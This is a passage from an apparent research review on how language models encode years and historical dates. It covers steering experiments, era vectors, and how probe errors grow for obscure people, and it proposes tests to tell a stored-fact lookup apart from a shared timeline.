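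A direction that affects the output may still encode something simpler than a year. The tense-switching swaps in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* worked at any layer from 4 to 22 of OLMo2-7B. They failed with random directions, in an untrained copy of the model, and with phrases that contain no year, such as "In summary there". But the test distinguishes only two tenses, so a single feature for "already past" would be enough to explain the result.

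The same study tested whether a single date for the present governs everything the models write. When a prompt gave a different current year, the year the models stated changed in 94.6% of cases across 351 target years, but the year at which their verbs switched from past to future moved in only 1.7%. The two behaviours also depended on different parts of the network. These results concern the current year, not the dates of people, but they are evidence against the idea that a model uses a single timeline whenever time matters.

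Govindan and colleagues intervened on the year features they had found with transcoders in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model questions whose answers change over time, such as who holds an office. A question could name a year or ask about the present. The score in the table is the probability of the answer for the present minus the probability of the answer for the named year, so it is negative when the model follows the named year.

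In one experiment, the researchers suppressed the 31 features that respond to every year while asking the model questions that named a year. In another, they asked about the present and amplified about 40 features specific to one year to push the answer towards that year.

| Year | Naming the year: unchanged | 31 year features suppressed | 31 random features suppressed | Asking about the present: unchanged | Features for the year amplified |
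|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.052 | 0.035 | −0.048 | 0.063 | −0.030 |
| 2021 | −0.062 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.073 | 0.002 |
| 2022 | −0.051 | 0.045 | −0.047 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| 2023 | −0.072 | 0.042 | −0.059 | 0.068 | −0.068 |
| 2024 | −0.012 | 0.012 | −0.006 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Suppressing the features reversed the sign in all five years, and suppressing random features did not. Amplifying the features reversed it in only two years and had no effect for 2024. Govindan and colleagues suggest that the model received mixed signals because they amplified the features at too many tokens and left the words that ask about the present in the question. They also did not intervene on the attention steps that carry the year to the rest of the text.

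Suppression succeeded partly because it was drastic. Instead of just switching the features off, the researchers added 1 to each feature's activity and multiplied the sum by −2, so an activity of 3 became −8. The model then often gave answers that fitted neither question. For 2020, a score for how well its answers matched the reference answers fell from 0.908 to 0.381, compared with 0.736 after the random suppression. Amplification was modestly successful by the same kind of score, closing between about a fifth and three fifths of the gap between questions about the present and questions that named the year. Breaking a model's handling of dates is easier than steering it to a chosen date, so the difference between these results is weak evidence of how the dates are arranged.

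The 31 features respond to any year, so suppressing them shows that the model needs to recognise a year in the question, but not that it places years in order. In Qwen3-4B, the intervention also had a large effect on a set of school mathematics problems, which suggests that some of the features suppressed in that model are used for numbers in general. The intervention had no such effect in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B.

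### Steering towards a historical period

An and colleagues tried to shift a model's whole way of writing to another period, in English and Chinese. They asked each model to carry out the same tasks in the persona of someone from each era, such as describing a spring morning or explaining an eclipse. They averaged the activations for each era and subtracted the modern average to get a vector for each of three past eras, Old, Middle and Early Modern. In a more elaborate version, they mixed in activations from real historical texts and fitted a smooth curve through the eras, so they could also steer to points between them. During generation, they added the chosen vector, scaled to 5% to 15% of the activation's length.

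The vectors strongly affect style. Asked how to live a good life, Qwen2.5-14B wrote sentences with "thou" and "vertue" under the Early Modern English vector, and passages of Old English under the Old English vector. To test whether the vectors also changed its knowledge, An and colleagues asked it for lists of things such as inventions and philosophers. They measured leakage, the share of listed items that come from after the target era, and precision, the share that do not.

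| Model | Leakage, one vector per era | Leakage, curve | Precision, one vector per era | Precision, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.338 | 0.260 | 0.362 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.370 | 0.356 | 0.613 | 0.644 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.597 | 0.530 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.260 | 0.449 | 0.740 | 0.518 |

The curve helped the base model but worsened the results for Llama and Gemma. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the best method mixed in the historical texts but did not use a curve. The standard deviations are mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, about equal to the differences or larger. These results weakly support the claim that a continuous timeline guides the models' knowledge.

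By definition, leakage and precision should add up to 1 for any answer that names something datable. For the base model, they add up to 0.70 with separate vectors and 0.87 with the curve, probably because some answers named nothing datable and scored zero on both. A low leakage rate can therefore be partly due to the model no longer giving usable answers.

An and colleagues also added English vectors to Chinese prompts and Chinese vectors to English prompts. An Old English vector made the model answer a Chinese prompt in Old English, and an Old Chinese vector made it answer an English prompt in Classical Chinese. If the vectors encoded only the period, the Old English vector should have produced Old Chinese. The results fit better with vectors that encode a language and a style together than with the robust, language-independent representation of time that An and colleagues infer from them.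 They also found that style and period are hard to separate, which supports the first interpretation.

### What a successful shift shows about a timeline

A successful shift shows that the model's output depends on something along the probe's direction, at the layers and tokens where the researchers intervened. This dependence is well established for the popular people and prompts that Heinzerling and Inui tested. It does not show what the direction represents, because all three readings predict that some shift will work. If the model places people on a shared timeline, the shift moves Popper to a later date. If it looks up an era label, the shift replaces one label with another. If the activation holds word associations, the shift makes Popper's name resemble the names of later people, and the model gives a date that would suit them.

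Steering that works in one context may also fail in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the same intervention on answers to questions about chakras had opposite effects with an empty prompt and after a long conversation. A year direction found on short questions needs testing in other contexts, such as long conversations, before anyone treats it as the model's general representation of time.

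How far the answers shift is more informative than whether they shift. If the model places years on a straight timeline, the same push should move everyone by about the same number of years, whether they were born in 1600 or 1900. If it uses era labels, the answers should stay the same as the push grows and then jump, as Popper's often do, although a preference for common years could also cause this. If songs and people share a scale, a direction fitted to songs should move people's dates by the corresponding amount. This would test for a shared scale more directly than using a direction fitted to one list to read dates from another.

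Checking what else changes after a shift could show whether the model uses a timeline or looks up single facts. If a push moves Popper's birth to 2012, a model that reasons from his position in time should also deny that he could have published a book in 1934 or met Sigmund Freud, who died in 1939. If the push has changed only one stored fact, the model would give the new birth year but the same answers about his book and his contemporaries. Ernest Davis proposed a similar test for misplaced cities, but here the researcher chooses the error and knows its size. The nearest existing result is the correlation of 0.68 between shifted birth years and stated death years, which a general push towards larger numbers could also explain.

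## Measuring how errors grow for obscure names

A language model can't deduce the year a person died, so it has to learn it from its training text, and it probably has to see the name many times to retain it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calls such facts incompressible because a model must store each one separately, however good its training is. Li's example is the year an institution was founded. If a model can narrow the date to between 1500 and 2025, about 500 years remain possible, so storing the right one takes about 9 bits.

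The same arithmetic applies to death years. If they were spread evenly over 3,000 years, specifying the century would take about 5 bits, and specifying the year within it would take another 6 to 7. A model that saw a name only a few times in training may therefore have stored the century but not the year. R² would barely change until the model started getting centuries wrong.

Gurnee and Tegmark filtered their lists for fame, so their scores are probably higher than they would be for ordinary names. Their lowest scores were for a list of places in New York City that included schools, churches and public housing. Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.219 there, against 0.881 for places worldwide. They attributed the gap to the obscurity of the places, but part of it comes from the smaller area, because an error of ten kilometres matters much more within one city than on a world map. Low scores for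 obscure people may likewise not be due to obscurity alone.

### People with and without an entity vector

The most direct evidence for dates comes from an appendix in which Barenholtz split the people in the test set into 4,710 with a Wikipedia2Vec entity vector and 2,606 without one. A missing vector usually means that the English Wikipedia had no article on the person in 2018, or few links to it. He fitted each probe on all the training names and scored the two groups separately.

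As he points out, R² drops partly because the dates of people without a vector are less spread out (396 years against 482). The last two columns give typical (root mean square) errors, estimated from the scores with the earlier formula. These estimates are not in his paper.

| Representation | R² with a vector | R² without | Typical error with a vector | Typical error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
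| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.68 | about 204 years | about 224 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 0.60 | about 250 years | about 250 years |
| fastText | 0.61 | 0.47 | about 301 years | about 288 years |
| GloVe | 0.53 | 0.40 | about 330 years | about 307 years |

Llama-2-7B's error is only a tenth larger for obscure names. If it had stayed at 204 years, the R² would still have fallen to 0.73 because the obscure names' dates are less spread out, so the narrower spread explains about three fifths of the drop in R². For Pythia-2.8B, the narrower spread explains the whole drop. The static embeddings' error in years is slightly smaller for the obscure group.

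The correction also has a weakness, because a narrower range of dates makes guessing easier. Always giving the average year would miss by 482 years for people with a vector and 396 for people without. Llama-2-7B's probe removes 58% of that error for the first group and 43% for the second. Its dates for obscure people are therefore almost as close in years, but more of that accuracy comes from the narrow range and less from anything the model learned about the person.

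The median errors suggest a larger effect. Llama-2-7B's median is 84 years for people with a vector and 95 for everyone, which implies roughly 120 for people without one if the frequency of large errors falls exponentially with their size. The estimate is rough partly because the two medians come from probes fitted on different training names. GloVe's median is 175 years in both cases.

Having an entity vector is also a crude measure of fame, because it divides people into only two groups, and those groups differ in more than fame. Dates are more spread out among people with a vector, which suggests that this group includes more figures from antiquity, for whom every probe makes its largest errors. That would make the group's errors larger for a reason unrelated to fame and hide part of the advantage of being well known.

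No published study of year probes appears to have measured error against a graded scale of fame. The closest study is about places. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) fitted probes to Gurnee and Tegmark's worldwide list and looked for what correlated with large errors. A place's population did not correlate with error, but the number of times its country's name appeared in a sample of the training text did, mildly, though the correlation was not statistically significant in the smallest model. If dates behave the same way, the amount of text about a person's century may matter as well as the amount about the person.

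Godey and colleagues also found that errors were more unevenly distributed across countries in larger models, and concluded that scale can amplify bias. However, they measured inequality relative to the average error, and errors fell on every continent as models grew. If a larger model cuts errors to a tenth for well-covered countries and to a half for the others, inequality rises by this measure even though the model has improved everywhere.

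### Popularity and factual recall

The link between fame and recall is much better established for questions than for probes. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested ten models on 14,000 questions built from Wikidata and measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every kind of question, and the correlation was strongest, at roughly 0.4, in GPT-3 davinci-003. Increasing model size improved accuracy mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and davinci-003 got 19%.

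Questions about a subject's country were an exception: accuracy was high and unrelated to popularity. Models seemed to guess the country from the form of the name. A name also indicates a person's era, which would explain why GloVe's errors don't grow for obscure people. Fame should therefore affect accuracy more for the exact year than for the century.

Li's results suggest why accuracy on the least popular questions seemed to improve little as models grew. Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity and found that overall accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. Within a single tier, Li models accuracy as an S-shaped curve that is flat for small models, climbs once they are large enough and then levels off. For rare facts, the models of 2022 may have been on the initial flat part of the curve.

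That would also help explain why going from 7 to 70 billion parameters improved Llama 2's scores less for historical figures than for artworks or headlines. If so, the improvement should be concentrated among moderately well-known people. Scores would improve little for the most famous people, whose dates the small model already had, or for the most obscure, whose dates the large model still lacks.

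A wrong answer may not mean that a model lacks the knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts a model has stored from facts it can retrieve. The paper counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the passage that precedes it in the Wikipedia article, and as directly recalled if the model also answers four differently worded questions about it without first reasoning at length. The table compares results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the least viewed and most viewed fifths of the paper's Wikipedia pages.

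| Facts | Stored | Directly recalled, of those stored |
|---|---|---|
| Most viewed pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Least viewed pages | 94.5% | 63.3% |

Multiplying the columns shows that the model recalls about 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones. Storage accounts for only about 3 points of this 24-point gap. When the model could reason before answering, its recall improved by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

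Small models, however, fail to store many facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Llama-2-7B is an older model near the small end of that range, so many of its errors on obscure people probably come from missing dates. This explanation may not hold for larger models.

### Plotting error against fame

A researcher could extend Barenholtz's comparison with the released list of historical figures. The list's Wikidata identifiers link to each person's Wikipedia pages, whose view counts give a measure of fame. Grouping people into bins that each cover a tenfold range of views would keep a few celebrities from dominating. People with no English article would go in a separate bin.

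Page views measure how often readers look up a name, which can differ from how often the name appears in the text a model learns from. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views with the number of times names appear in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles and found a rank correlation of only 0.35. A weak relationship between page views and error could therefore arise because page views are a poor measure of fame. Counting names in the training text would be better in principle, and it is possible for Pythia, whose training text is public, but names can be ambiguous. Godey and colleagues avoided counting place names because, for instance, a count for the Swiss town of Fully would include every use of the English word "fully".

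Each bin needs a similar mix of death years, or fame will again be confused with period. Every prediction should also come from a probe that was not fitted on that person. The median error per bin is then the natural summary, but it can conceal a growing number of people whom the model doesn't know. Suppose a probe misses by 50 years when the model knows a person and by 400 years when it doesn't:

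| Share of people the model doesn't know | Median error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 years | 135 years |
| 40% | 50 years | 256 years |
| 60% | 400 years | 311 years |

The median error stays at 50 years and then jumps, although the model's knowledge declines steadily. Also reporting the share of people whom the probe misses by more than two centuries would show this decline.

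The errors also have a direction, because the less information an activation contains about a date, the closer the prediction lies to the average year. For this list the average is about 1430, judging by the periods into which Barenholtz divided it. Llama-2-7B's predictions cover about 78% of the distance from the average to the true year, so people who died in 1830 get a predicted date of about 1742. In an obscure bin where the figure was 50%, they would get 1630, and at zero they would get 1430. Plotting this percentage against page views would show how quickly the date information fades as names become more obscure.

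Some wrong dates will come from shared names rather than from that pull. The philosopher Francis Bacon died in 1626 and the painter Francis Bacon in 1992, and the name alone doesn't identify which of them the label refers to. An obscure person who shares a name with a celebrity will tend to get the celebrity's date. These errors should be removed or counted separately, because they don't show whether the model has information about the person.

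### Unknown dates and unreadable dates

A probe can miss a date because the model never learned it or because the probe fails to decode it from the activation. Asking the model for the year of death helps distinguish the two. An exactly correct year is good evidence that the model learned the date, since a guess within the right century would be correct only about one time in a hundred.

The researcher can then take only the people whose dates the model gives correctly and compare the probe's errors across the fame bins. If those errors are the same for famous and obscure people, the overall rise in error comes from the growing number of people whose dates the model can't give correctly. If the errors grow as fame falls, the probe is failing to recover some dates that the model can give.

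There are at least two reasons a linear probe might miss a date that the model knows. The model may not retrieve the date until a question calls for it, so the activation after a bare name lacks it. Takagi and colleagues found that probes scored higher when the prompt asked for the fact, and repeating this comparison at each level of fame would show whether obscure names benefit most. Or the date may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot use. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that linear representations of a relation form when its subject and object appear together often enough in the training text. That study covered pairs such as a landmark and its country, but a person who rarely appears next to a date could be a similar case. A flexible probe that beat the linear one only for obscure names would support this explanation.

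Calderon and colleagues' results show that a wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one. Prompting the model with the person's article up to the date of death would test whether the model has stored the date, but biographies usually give the birth year at the start, which narrows the answer to a few decades. The prompt would so have to leave out all other dates.

Grading answers only as right or wrong would also miss cases where the model knows a person's era but not the exact date. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) provides dates for grading such answers at several levels of precision, from exact dates to centuries. It covers 1,640 people from a Wikipedia list of its most important biographies, 1,539 of them with a death date. These people are all prominent, so this grading method would have to be applied to a less famous set.

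What the fame curve means depends on the labels. Errors against true dates reflect both the probe and the model's knowledge, while errors against the model's own answers reflect only the probe. The two kinds of label probably differ least for prominent people, the only ones Heinzerling and Inui sampled.

A researcher could make use of the difference between true dates and the dates the model states by fitting a separate probe to each in every bin. If the score against true dates fell as names became more obscure while the score against stated dates stayed high, the model would be confidently representing wrong dates. If both scores fell, the model's answers would depend on something the probe can't read from the name. The researcher would have to report errors in years here too, because a model that hasn't learned a date may give one of a few common years, which would narrow the spread of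 its answers and lower R² by itself.

### What the pattern implies for the three readings

If the model looks up an exact year for each person, the errors within a fame bin should form two groups, with small errors for people whose date it has stored and errors from guesses scattered around the average year for everyone else. The second group should grow as fame falls. If the model instead places people on a shared timeline, it could estimate someone's date from partial evidence, such as a battle they fought in or a teacher they had, so errors should widen gradually. But a timeline could also produce two groups, because the model can't place people it fails to recognise.

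The existing results do not fit a simple lookup of exact dates well. Llama-2-7B explains 68% of the variance in dates for people without an entity vector, so its predictions for them do not collapse towards the average year. But the model may have stored an era for many of these people, and their names alone give some information about their dates. GloVe has no vectors for individual people, yet it explains 40% of the variance.

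Llama-2-7B's advantage over GloVe is smaller for less famous people. Its typical error is about 126 years smaller than GloVe's for people with an entity vector and about 83 years smaller for people without one. This suggests that part of the advantage comes from knowledge about particular people. Either a lookup or a timeline could supply that knowledge, so the pattern does not favour one over the other.

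Invented people would give a cleaner test, because the model cannot have stored dates for them. A researcher could introduce a made-up composer as a pupil of Haydn, who died in 1809, and use the probe to read the date at the last token of the new name. The probe should give a date a generation after Haydn's if the model reasons about positions in time, but could read only Haydn's own date if the model just recalls stored dates. Only the extra generation would count as evidence, because vocabulary from Haydn's period could also pull the estimate towards the right century. With errors of about two centuries per name, the test would need averages over several hundred invented pupils and their real teachers.
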